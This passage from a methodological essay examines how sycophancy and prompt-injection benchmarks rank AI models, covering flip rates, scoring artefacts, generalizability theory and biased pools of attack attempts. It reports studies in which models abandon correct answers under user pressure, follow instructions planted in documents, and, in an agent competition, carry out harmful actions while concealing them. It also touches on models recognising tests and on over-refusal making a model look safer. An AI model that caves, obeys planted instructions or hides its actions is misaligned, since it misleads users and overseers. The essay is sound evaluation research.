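Retesting only the questions a model first got right also produces regression to the mean, in which results chosen because they were good tend to be worse the second time. Suppose two models take a four-option test of 100 questions. Model C knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, so on average it gets 85 right, 5 of them by luck. Model D knows 40 and guesses 60, so it averages 55 right, 15 by luck. An evaluator then asks each model the questions it got right again, without any pressure. Both models repeat the answers they know and guess again on the rest, so on average three quarters of their lucky answers become wrong. C loses 3.75 of its 85 right answers, or 4%, and D loses 11.25 of its 55, or 20%. If the evaluator counted these losses as signs of manipulation, D would appear nearly five times as manipulable as C.

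This effect can be large in real models. With no arguments in the prompt, GPT-5 nano on minimal reasoning gave its more common verdict on an appeal 72% of the time, on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time. Two fresh answers from GPT-5 nano would therefore disagree in up to 40% of cases (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), and two from Claude in up to 6%. Huang and Zhang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems when the user had said nothing. When they replayed a moral answer that a model gave in only a minority of its attempts, most models went back to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said, so a flip rate measured on such answers mostly reflects that return.

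Taking only each model's most likely reply avoids the random changes but hides how often the model caves. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that caves in 20% of sampled replies is still most likely to hold firm, so its measured flip rate under this method is zero. They sampled 20 replies per question instead.

Comparing models only on questions they all answered correctly gives them the same test but changes what it measures. In one experiment by Gupta and colleagues, moving a formatting instruction raised Qwen2.5-3B's caving rate by 14.3 points over the 42 questions it had answered correctly, and by 19.0 points over the 36 of those that Qwen3-4B had also answered correctly. The shared set also leaves out the harder questions, and some of a weak model's correct answers to the easier ones are still guesses. An evaluator can instead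 keep all the questions and estimate starting ability and susceptibility together in one statistical model.

### Initial confidence

Even without lucky guesses, models would differ in how many of their answers are close to changing. Huang and Zhang measured this by asking each moral question 21 times before applying pressure. The effect of a fairly confident opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where at least 4 of the 21 answers went the other way than on questions where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten least settled stories and by 25.5 over the whole set.

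A model's overall score therefore depends on how many of the test's questions are unsettled for that model. Suppose two models are equally susceptible at each level of certainty, both flipping on 10% of settled questions and 50% of unsettled ones. If 10 out of 100 questions are unsettled for the first model and 40 are unsettled for the second, the first will flip on 14% of all questions and the second on 26%.

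Certainty is only part of the explanation, though. Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on the stories where all 21 of its answers had agreed. Such stories made up most of the set, so they contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that moved most in response to opinions.

A model's stated confidence is a less reliable guide than its repeated answers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, lower stated confidence at the start predicted earlier flips. But asking for a confidence score lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, so the measurement itself affected the result. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), a test of model judges, found that 49% of decisions reversed under persuasion, although the judges had stated high confidence in all of them. Disagreement between judges was more informative. Decisions flipped in 43% of cases where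 the judges had first agreed and in 75% of cases where they had disagreed, though they had disagreed in only 17 cases.

An evaluator might try to equalise models' initial confidence by choosing clear questions. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. This ensures high initial confidence only for GPT-4o, which was not among their six target models. A model with 3 billion parameters can still be close to guessing on the same questions.

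### Percentage points or logits?

Suppose pressure lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 85% and model B's from 60% to 45%. B lost 15 percentage points and A lost 10, so B looks easier to manipulate. In logits, A's drop was about twice as large as B's: 1.21 (from 2.94 to 1.73) compared with 0.61 (from 0.41 to −0.20). If B had also dropped by 1.21 logits, its accuracy would have ended at 31%.

The same reversal occurs in Tan and colleagues' data. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28.5 points, from 55.9% to 27.3%, while Mistral-7B-v0.2's fell by 17.7 points, from 24.2% to 6.4%. In logits, Mistral's drop was larger, at 1.53 compared with 1.21 for GPT-4o. Mistral started at 24.2%, so its accuracy couldn't have fallen by as many points as GPT-4o's.

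Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many extra wrong answers users will see. Logits are better for measuring how strongly the pressure affected the model, as long as the chance of a right answer follows the logistic curve. An average over many questions may not follow it. An accuracy of 95% can mean a 95% chance on every question, or certainty on 90 questions out of 100 and a 50% chance on the other ten. In the second case, pressure that sways only those ten answers can't bring accuracy below 90%, however strong it is.

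Logits are also sensitive to small errors near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, a starting score could easily be off by two points by chance. If A had started at 97% instead of 95%, its drop would have been 1.74 logits instead of 1.21. The same two-point increase in B's starting score would have raised its drop only from 0.61 to 0.69.

When manipulation pushes a model's marks up, the top of the scale limits how far they can rise. On one maths benchmark, the most effective cue raised the average mark that Qwen2.5-72B gave to faulty solutions from 2.62 to 2.76, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 3.92 to 4.03. Qwen's average rose more in marks (0.14 against 0.11) and in per cent (5.4% against 2.8%), which is the measure Hwang and colleagues report. But GPT-3.5 started closer to the maximum of 5, so its increase was 10% of the distance it had left, compared with 6% for Qwen.

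Accuracy and flip rates can be linked even when nobody pressures the model. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how often a model's answer changes when an evaluator reorders the options in a multiple-choice question. Because at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong, high accuracy limits the flip rate. But the correlation was still about −0.9 when accuracy was measured on a separate set of questions. A persuasion test that reports only flips may therefore partly rank models by accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) avoids merging the two by reporting a gap, a push and a flip separately.

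### Testing in both directions

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on any test that applies only misleading pressure. Tan and colleagues came close to producing such a model by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of resisting wrong arguments. They trained another copy on examples of both resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones. The table shows the results on the safety questions.

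| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained in both directions | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 26.3% |

The copy trained only to resist does best of the five in the first column, where GPT-4o also beats GPT-4o mini. The second column shows that the resistant copy had almost stopped responding to the messages. The share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers abandoned is a rough measure of how well a model tells good corrections from bad ones. The copy trained in both directions comes first on this measure with 56 points, followed by GPT-4o mini with 39 and GPT-4o with 14, while the resistant copy scores about half a point.

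The question sets are still unequal in this design, because the questions differ both between the two columns and from one model to the next. For example, training Llama only to resist persuasion also raised its initial accuracy on the safety questions from 72% to 90%, which left 47 wrong answers to correct instead of 132.

Accepting a correction is also not always good judgement. Averaged over both kinds of question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini switched to the right answer in 78% of cases when the user only repeated it, and in 86% when the user offered evidence. Most of these switches needed no evidence, so if yielding is warranted only when the user supports the claim, some of them were unwarranted even though the final answer was right. The two models adopted a repeated wrong answer in only 32% of cases, which suggests that they used what they already knew to tell right answers from wrong ones.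 The seven smaller models accepted a repeated answer in 84% of cases when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

A better two-sided test varies the evidence as well as the direction. *FIGS* (2026) includes 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through and the model should revise its position. The researchers ran these conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and scored them with the rule from SYCON, an older benchmark that counts changes of side. The rule recorded a flip in 25 of the 55, and a leaderboard of flip rates would have counted each of those flips against the model.

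Two-sided designs can also estimate how many of the changes in a model's answers are noise. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs right and wrong first answers from the model with right and wrong opinions from the user, and reports a flip rate for each of the four combinations. If the user agrees with the model's first answer and the model then changes it, the model is not following the user, whether that answer was right or wrong. How often this happens suggests how many of the apparently sycophantic flips would have happened anyway.

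Results for Claude Opus 5 show why the second direction matters for current models. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, pressure did not shift its answers, even on questions where they had been split, so it ranks first by flip rate. But the stories have no agreed right answer and the user's message contained no evidence, so the result can't distinguish good judgement from rigidity. Opus also rarely adopted suggestions from a trustworthy source in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, so rigidity is at least possible.

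## Experiments that vary the task format

If a ranking reflects how well models resist manipulation, it should stay much the same when an evaluator changes only the format of the questions. Few experiments test this directly, and their results conflict.

### The same questions, with and without answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 70 opinion questions in which a user presses for a particular answer, once in multiple-choice form and once in open-ended form. On average, the models resisted the user in 33.7% of multiple-choice trials and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 resisted most often in the multiple-choice form, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended form.

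With 70 questions, each model's rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the change of leader could be partly due to chance. Gringras also scored the formats differently. A program read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the free-text replies, so some of the gap may come from the judge.

A larger experiment by Gringras avoids both problems. Models answered 500 such questions directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that take a model through extra steps. In one scaffold, called map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model in effect worked on an open question before choosing from the original list. The same program read off the final letter in every condition.

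Averaged over the models, map-reduce raised resistance by 0.4 points, which is within chance. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. When the models answered directly, the most and least resistant were 38 points apart (49% and 11%), so the relative movement between Opus and Llama was almost as large as the whole spread. (Gringras built the experiment's software mainly with Opus 4.6, which is a possible source of bias, though it would be an odd one if it hurt Opus in this scaffold.)

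The number of turns also affects models differently. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found sycophancy in 7.0% of multi-turn responses and 2.5% of single-turn ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.4% in multi-turn conversations and 0.8% in single-turn ones, but both rates are so low that the difference matters little in practice. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Grok sided with the user much less in longer conversations. The direction of the effect also depended on the dataset, as extra turns raised sycophancy in the models' reasoning on questions about pathology images and lowered it on the other datasets.

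### Statements, scenarios and behaviour

Some evaluators ask models to describe themselves instead of putting them under pressure. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies that matter for chatbots, such as sycophantic agreement, hedging and refusing harmless requests. Of these, 240 were statements that a model rated from 1 to 5, for example that it tends to "express agreement rather than voice my objection". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

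For each of 12 tendencies, Contreras compared how the models ranked on the statements with how they ranked on the scenarios. The correlation averaged −0.067, so a model's rank in one format didn't predict its rank in the other. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because models' scores on the statements were nearly identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with correlations of at least 0.965.

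This is weaker evidence about format than Gringras's, because the scenarios differ from the statements in content as well. Each tendency also had only five scenarios, and a score based on so few items is noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero.

Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with the models' behaviour. The models replied to 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Across five broad traits, the average correlation between a model's self-description and its ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings limited how high these correlations could go, but only to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. An evaluator who asks models how easily they give in to users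 should therefore not expect the answers to predict which models give in most easily.

### Models as manipulators

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how often models manipulate others, not how easily they are manipulated, so it bears on susceptibility only by analogy. It is still useful as a test of whether models rank in the same order on a social tendency when the task changes.

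The study put six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The first five were a bargaining game, a debate, a game about sharing a common fund, a sales conversation and a hiring-style committee. The researchers ranked the models in each of these five, using the trials in which the instructions permitted manipulation. The rank correlation between environments averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs. Four of the correlations were negative and none exceeded 0.55. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales conversation.

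With six models, any one of these correlations could easily be off by 0.4, so the average is more informative than the individual pairs. The environments also measure different things. Scoring in the debate takes skill, because the model has to shift the beliefs of a jury, while a model can score in the sales conversation just by being willing to give false or misleading answers. Low correlations are therefore less surprising here than they would be between two formats of the same question. Zaman and colleagues also reworded the instructions in two environments, and the effect of the instructions on manipulation stayed within 20% of its original size. The task changed the order of the models, but there is little sign that the wording did.

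### Crude scoring as an explanation

Earlier research on knowledge tests suggested that wording alone could change how models rank. *GYROval* cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, for 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts produced roughly opposite rankings of the models. In another case, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models.

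Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. A common way to score a multiple-choice test is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write a reply. Under that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When the researchers let the models reply freely and had another model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer, most of the variation disappeared.

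The rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open-weight models under both methods and for all seven models under the judge.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, four models | Model judge, four models | Model judge, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

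The four-model columns are the fair comparison, because much of the stability in the last column comes from adding three stronger commercial models, which almost any template would rank above the others. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the four open-weight models still often changed rank between templates. When people checked one model's answers on that benchmark, they reached the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates for 52% of the questions.

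Even so, the scoring explanation has good support. On MATH, where the conventional scoring program recognises equivalent ways of writing an answer, rankings were as stable under the program as under the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a clear example in the knowledge test MMLU. One of five prompt variants left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the test software cut many of the longer replies short. Messing excluded that variant, and differences between prompts then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Counting the truncated replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

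If a ranking changes with the prompt, an evaluator should therefore check the scoring first. But the argument applies only to rewording questions that have a correct answer, when the models are not under pressure. It doesn't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions under map-reduce, since the scoring was the same throughout.

Rankings can also be highly correlated and still differ at the top. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for a single model on random samples of 200 MMLU questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.86, but only one pair in ten had the same best prompt. The same can happen to a ranking of models when several near the top have similar scores.

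### Planted instructions in three formats

Search systems can use language models as rankers, which read several documents and pick the most relevant to a query. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in documents that a model had not picked and counted how often the model then put the altered document first. They tested three formats, in which the model chose between two documents, chose one of four, or put four in order. The table shows success rates on queries from a 2019 web-search test set for two kinds of planted instruction, here numbered 1 and 2.

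| Model | 1: choose from two | 1: choose from four | 1: order four | 2: choose from two | 2: choose from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% | 99.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% | 95.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
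| Gemma-3-27B | 70.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

For instruction 1, the format changed the rates a great deal but barely affected the order. Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in 8% of cases with two documents and 84% with four, yet it was the second most resistant model in all three formats. Ranking the eight models on these figures gives correlations between formats of 0.81 to 0.98. For instruction 2, the correlation between the two formats is only 0.36, mainly because Qwen3-1.7B went from second most vulnerable to most resistant. (The researchers had to correct the wording of instruction 2 for the ordering task, so that format isn't comparable.)

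Yin and colleagues also compared success rates across datasets. The correlation was 0.995 between the 2019 queries and a 2020 set, and 0.969 between web search and specialised collections such as biomedical papers. They conclude that vulnerability is mainly a property of the model. The correlations are strong evidence that changing the documents and queries makes little difference to which models are vulnerable. But the task formats stayed the same, so we can't tell from these results whether the models would rank in the same order in a different format.

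A model may also look safe because it can't use the task's format. Two models from the older Flan-T5 series scored 0% on the ordering task because they never produced a valid list, with or without a planted instruction. That score is no evidence that they resist planted instructions, though they may, since they followed under 8% of them in the other formats.

### Generalizability theory

Whether a ranking survives a new format or a new set of items is a question about where the variation in scores comes from. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, answers it by splitting the variation into parts. A model's score on one item in one format is

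score = average + model + format + item + (model × format) + (model × item) + noise

The model part is how much more resistant this model is than the average model, across all formats and items. The format part is how much a format raises or lowers all models' scores, and the item part is how much an item does so. The model × format part, called an interaction, is how much this model gains or loses in this format beyond what its own average and the format's average would predict. A format can be any choice the evaluator might reasonably have made differently, including the language of the test.

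A format effect that is the same for all models does not change their ranking. If open questions raise every model's resistance by 20 points, the gaps between models stay the same. The effect still matters for estimating how often a model gives in, or for comparing one model's multiple-choice score with another's open-ended score. If the format affects some models differently from others (an interaction), the gaps change and can reverse. The average shift gives little information about these differences. Under map-reduce, for example, the scores of Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions.

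A format can have the same effect on every model when measured in logits but different effects when measured in percentage points. Suppose it raises every model's resistance by exactly 1 logit. A model at 50% resistance rises to 73% and a model at 90% rises to 96%, which looks like an interaction in percentage points. An equal shift in logits can't change the order of the models, so an evaluator who finds an interaction should check whether it reverses the order of any two models or only narrows the gap between them near the ceiling.

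The theory summarises how well a test ranks models in one number, the generalizability coefficient:

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × format) / F + V(model × item) / N]

V is the variance of each part, F is the number of formats and N is the number of items. For simplicity, the model × item part includes the noise. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores on this test and on another test of the same size with newly drawn formats and items. It omits the shared format and item effects because they cancel when every model takes the same test.

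Suppose the variances are 0.04 for model, 0.03 for model × format and 0.20 for model × item (invented figures, in squared units of the test's scale). With one format and 400 items, the denominator is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.20/400 = 0.0705, so the coefficient is 0.04 / 0.0705, or 0.57. The other rows use different values of F and N.

| Formats | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 800 | 0.57 |
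| 2 | 400 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.92 |

The model × item variance is by far the largest of the three components, but averaging over 400 items has already reduced it to almost nothing, and doubling the items would only halve the remainder. The model × format variance remains in full, and only adding formats can reduce it. If the components are normally distributed, testing with one format ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 77% of the time, and testing with five formats does so 88% of the time.

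Testing more formats does not require more responses. An evaluator can divide the 400 items at random among five formats, 80 to each, and still reach 0.86. Putting every item in every format takes five times as many responses, but it separates the effects of the format from the effects of the items.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other formats. A company that will only ever use a model in chat, and tests it in chat, has no reason to treat the model × format part as error, because a model that does unusually well in chat will go on doing so. Adding that part to the numerator makes the coefficient for one format and 400 items 0.07 / 0.0705, or 0.99, though the same data can still be mediocre evidence about resistance in general.

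What counts as signal also depends on the question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, tests whether prompts differ reliably. The numerator of its formula is the variance between prompts, and differences in how models respond to a prompt count as error.

### Estimates from real tests

Researchers have estimated these variances for several kinds of AI test, though seldom for susceptibility to manipulation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a technique that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether the model represents a prompt as a test. The technique requires example prompts that announce a test and others that don't, and Noël tried 36 combinations of wording for these prompts on four Qwen2.5 models.

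Differences between models made up 0.8% of the variance in the resulting scores. The model × prompt variance was 13.4 times the model × item variance, a more extreme version of the pattern in the worked example. With one combination of wordings, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Depending on the wording, larger models appeared either more or less aware of being tested, with correlations between score and size from −0.99 to +0.94. The scores measure internal activity in four small models from one family, so they can't be used to estimate how large the interaction is in a sycophancy test. But they show that a published comparison can depend almost entirely on which prompt was chosen.

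Messing's variance decomposition found that prompt wording had little effect on average, but the prompts were the instructions to the judges. The responses being judged stayed the same, so the result can't show how the tested models would react to a new format. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% and disagreement between judges over particular items for another 16.7%. The wording also affected judges differently, and that interaction accounted for 12.4%.

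On MMLU, which doesn't use a judge, Messing varied the prompts given to the tested models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the question × model interaction for 10.5%, and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. The 80% matters when estimating a single model's accuracy, but it largely cancels out when comparing models, because a hard question tends to be hard for every model. The prompt share is low partly because Messing's method requires all variants to keep the same answer format. The experiment supports Hua and colleagues' findings on paraphrases, but it didn't test what happens when an evaluator switches from multiple choice to conversation.

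The shares of variance also depend on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were and 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. An evaluator planning a sycophancy test therefore can't rely on shares from a knowledge test, and needs to run a small pilot study with the models, formats and scoring that the sycophancy test will use.

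Such a pilot needs a reasonable number of models, because the evaluator estimates V(model) from that sample. Gringras calculated a coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score based on four benchmarks and six models. The 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be worthless or good.

For agents, the nearest equivalent of a task format is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model × harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so two equally capable models would typically differ by about 5 points (3.5 × √2) on any one harness. The leaderboard's error margins, which cover only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models.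 When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

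## How the choice of manipulation attempts affects the ranking

An evaluator who tests flattery with eight messages could have written eight others. Readers usually want to know how models respond to flattery in general, so the eight messages are a sample from a much larger population, and the models might rank differently on another sample. Error margins based only on the number of trials don't include this variation.

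### Attempts as a sample

Psychologists dealt with the same problem in experiments on words. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, argued that words and sentences differ from one another just as participants do, and that a statistical test has to allow for both kinds of variation. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells Clark's thought experiment. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs at random and give them to many participants. One gets a significantly higher result for nouns and the other for verbs. Both results hold for the words used, but neither generalizes to all nouns and verbs, because each experimenter treated the words as fixed, as though every experimenter would use the same ones.

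Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complained that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, such as photographs of faces.

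In a comparison of two named chatbots, the models are fixed, because the reader wants to know about those two, and the attempts are random. Suppose an evaluator tries eight false-authority messages on two models, with 250 questions per message, and the models give in on 20% and 25% of their 2,000 trials each. If all the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap would run from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. But suppose the gap varies from message to message, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only eight observations of the gap, its standard error is 10/√8, or 3.5 points, and the interval runs from −3.4 to 13.4. The evaluator would need more messages to narrow it, because more questions per message would barely help.

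A reanalysis of a well-known maths benchmark shows how much the choice of test questions can matter. The original study took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did worse on the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and treated the 100 problems as a sample. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for that, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant. The other models may still have got slightly worse, since a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no change. But 5,000 variants of 100 problems are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate problems.

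### Attempts selected against one model

A larger sample doesn't help if the evaluator selects it in a way that favours one model. Evaluators often drop attempts that don't work, because attempts that every model resists can't separate the models. Suppose two models each give in to 200 of 1,000 candidate attempts, and 80 of those attempts work on both. If the evaluator keeps only the 200 that worked on the first model, that model gives in to all of them and the second to only 40%. Keeping the 200 that worked on the second model reverses the result, although the two models are equally susceptible across the full 1,000.

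In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in 18 models, all far smaller than today's. They used four sets of questions about inference and common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the questions those classifiers could answer, and tested all 18 models on the rest. Filtering with a stronger model left questions that were harder for all the models. On one inference set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest one.

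The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On questions filtered with its own pre-trained version, a model usually fell several places and never rose. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, because the filtered scores on the inference sets were close together and near chance. But noise should have moved some models up too, so it doesn't explain why models did badly under their own filter.

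Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty when people wrote the questions. In a dataset whose writers had tried to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance. This evidence is weaker because question writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models in any dataset the study examined.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal benchmark whose makers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the answer options, got 20.4% right. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right under the same conditions. The remaining questions also seemed to reflect which model had been used to select them, but that result rests on twelve data points and depends heavily on one of them.

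*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked whether its filtering had favoured the five model families used to do it. It compared 15 models from those families with three from other families and attributed the large difference to the strong Claude and GPT models among the 15. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to tell whether a family is safer or benefited from the filtering.

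### Pools of successful attempts

Many security benchmarks are collections of manipulation attempts that worked on at least one model. More attempts work on models that are easy to manipulate, so these collections consist mostly of attempts that worked on weak models.

The best-documented case is a public competition on planted instructions, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

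The researchers then built a benchmark from the successes, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Of its 2,679 attempts, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from successes against Opus. Successes against seven models (Gemini, two from Amazon's Nova series, Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1, SecAlign and Kimi K2 Thinking) made up 70% of the benchmark. The cap reduced the imbalance. The published rates imply about 1,700 successes against Gemini and 60 against Opus, a ratio of nearly 30 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in the benchmark.

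The researchers reran the whole pool on every model, which shows how much the source matters.

| Model that supplied the attempts | Attempts in pool | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

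Opus gave in to 2.5% of all the attempts in the pool. An evaluator who used only Qwen's attempts would have reported 0%, and one who used only Opus's own would have reported at least 50%. Opus would still be among the more resistant models under most of these choices, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whose attempts the evaluator uses.

Opus might also have supplied few successful attempts because few people tried to break it. To guard against this, Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the models under random false names, and each participant's default model was in effect random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and success rates were not clearly related to that number. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 19,600, but at Opus's success rate, another 7,600 attempts would have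 added only about 38 successes.

This makes neglect an unlikely explanation for the gap between Opus and Gemini. It is weaker evidence about models with similar rates, because the number of participants is a poor measure of their skill. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and anyone who found something that worked could reuse it. This may be why successes against several models, including Gemini, came faster after the first few thousand attempts.

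Reuse also means that the pool contains fewer independent attempts than it appears to. The researchers found that one participant had 63 nearly identical successes across 21 of the 41 scenarios. Counting these as 63 separate pieces of evidence is the mistake Clark described.

### Attempts that don't belong in the test

A test has content validity if its items belong to the category it is supposed to cover. If some items don't, a model can get a bad score for behaving sensibly.

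Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks, ten in each of 16 categories. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities", even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited them. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly violated the policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

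Several of the requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. When asked about help with building an AI system for lobbying, for example, Llama 3 outlined the general steps. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy, so any successes recorded against it in this category came from the nine that did not clearly break it.

Such items change a ranking when models differ in how readily they answer harmless requests. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of the harmful requests, but one answers 95% of the harmless requests and the other only 50%. If a fifth of the test requests are harmless, the first model has an attack success rate of 35% and the second has 26%. The second looks safer only because it refuses more harmless requests.

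Selecting for difficulty can make this worse. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, human annotators agreed less often on the questions that remained after filtering with stronger models. Those questions could have been hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. An evaluator who keeps only the attempts that change a strong model's answer may likewise end up with many cases in which changing it was reasonable. Dziemian and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing actions that the user would clearly not want, such as marking an e-mail about a contract deadline as read.

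### Models that recognise a test

A manipulation attempt that belongs in the test can still look artificial, and a model may then recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort a ranking if some models recognise tests more often than others or react differently when they do.

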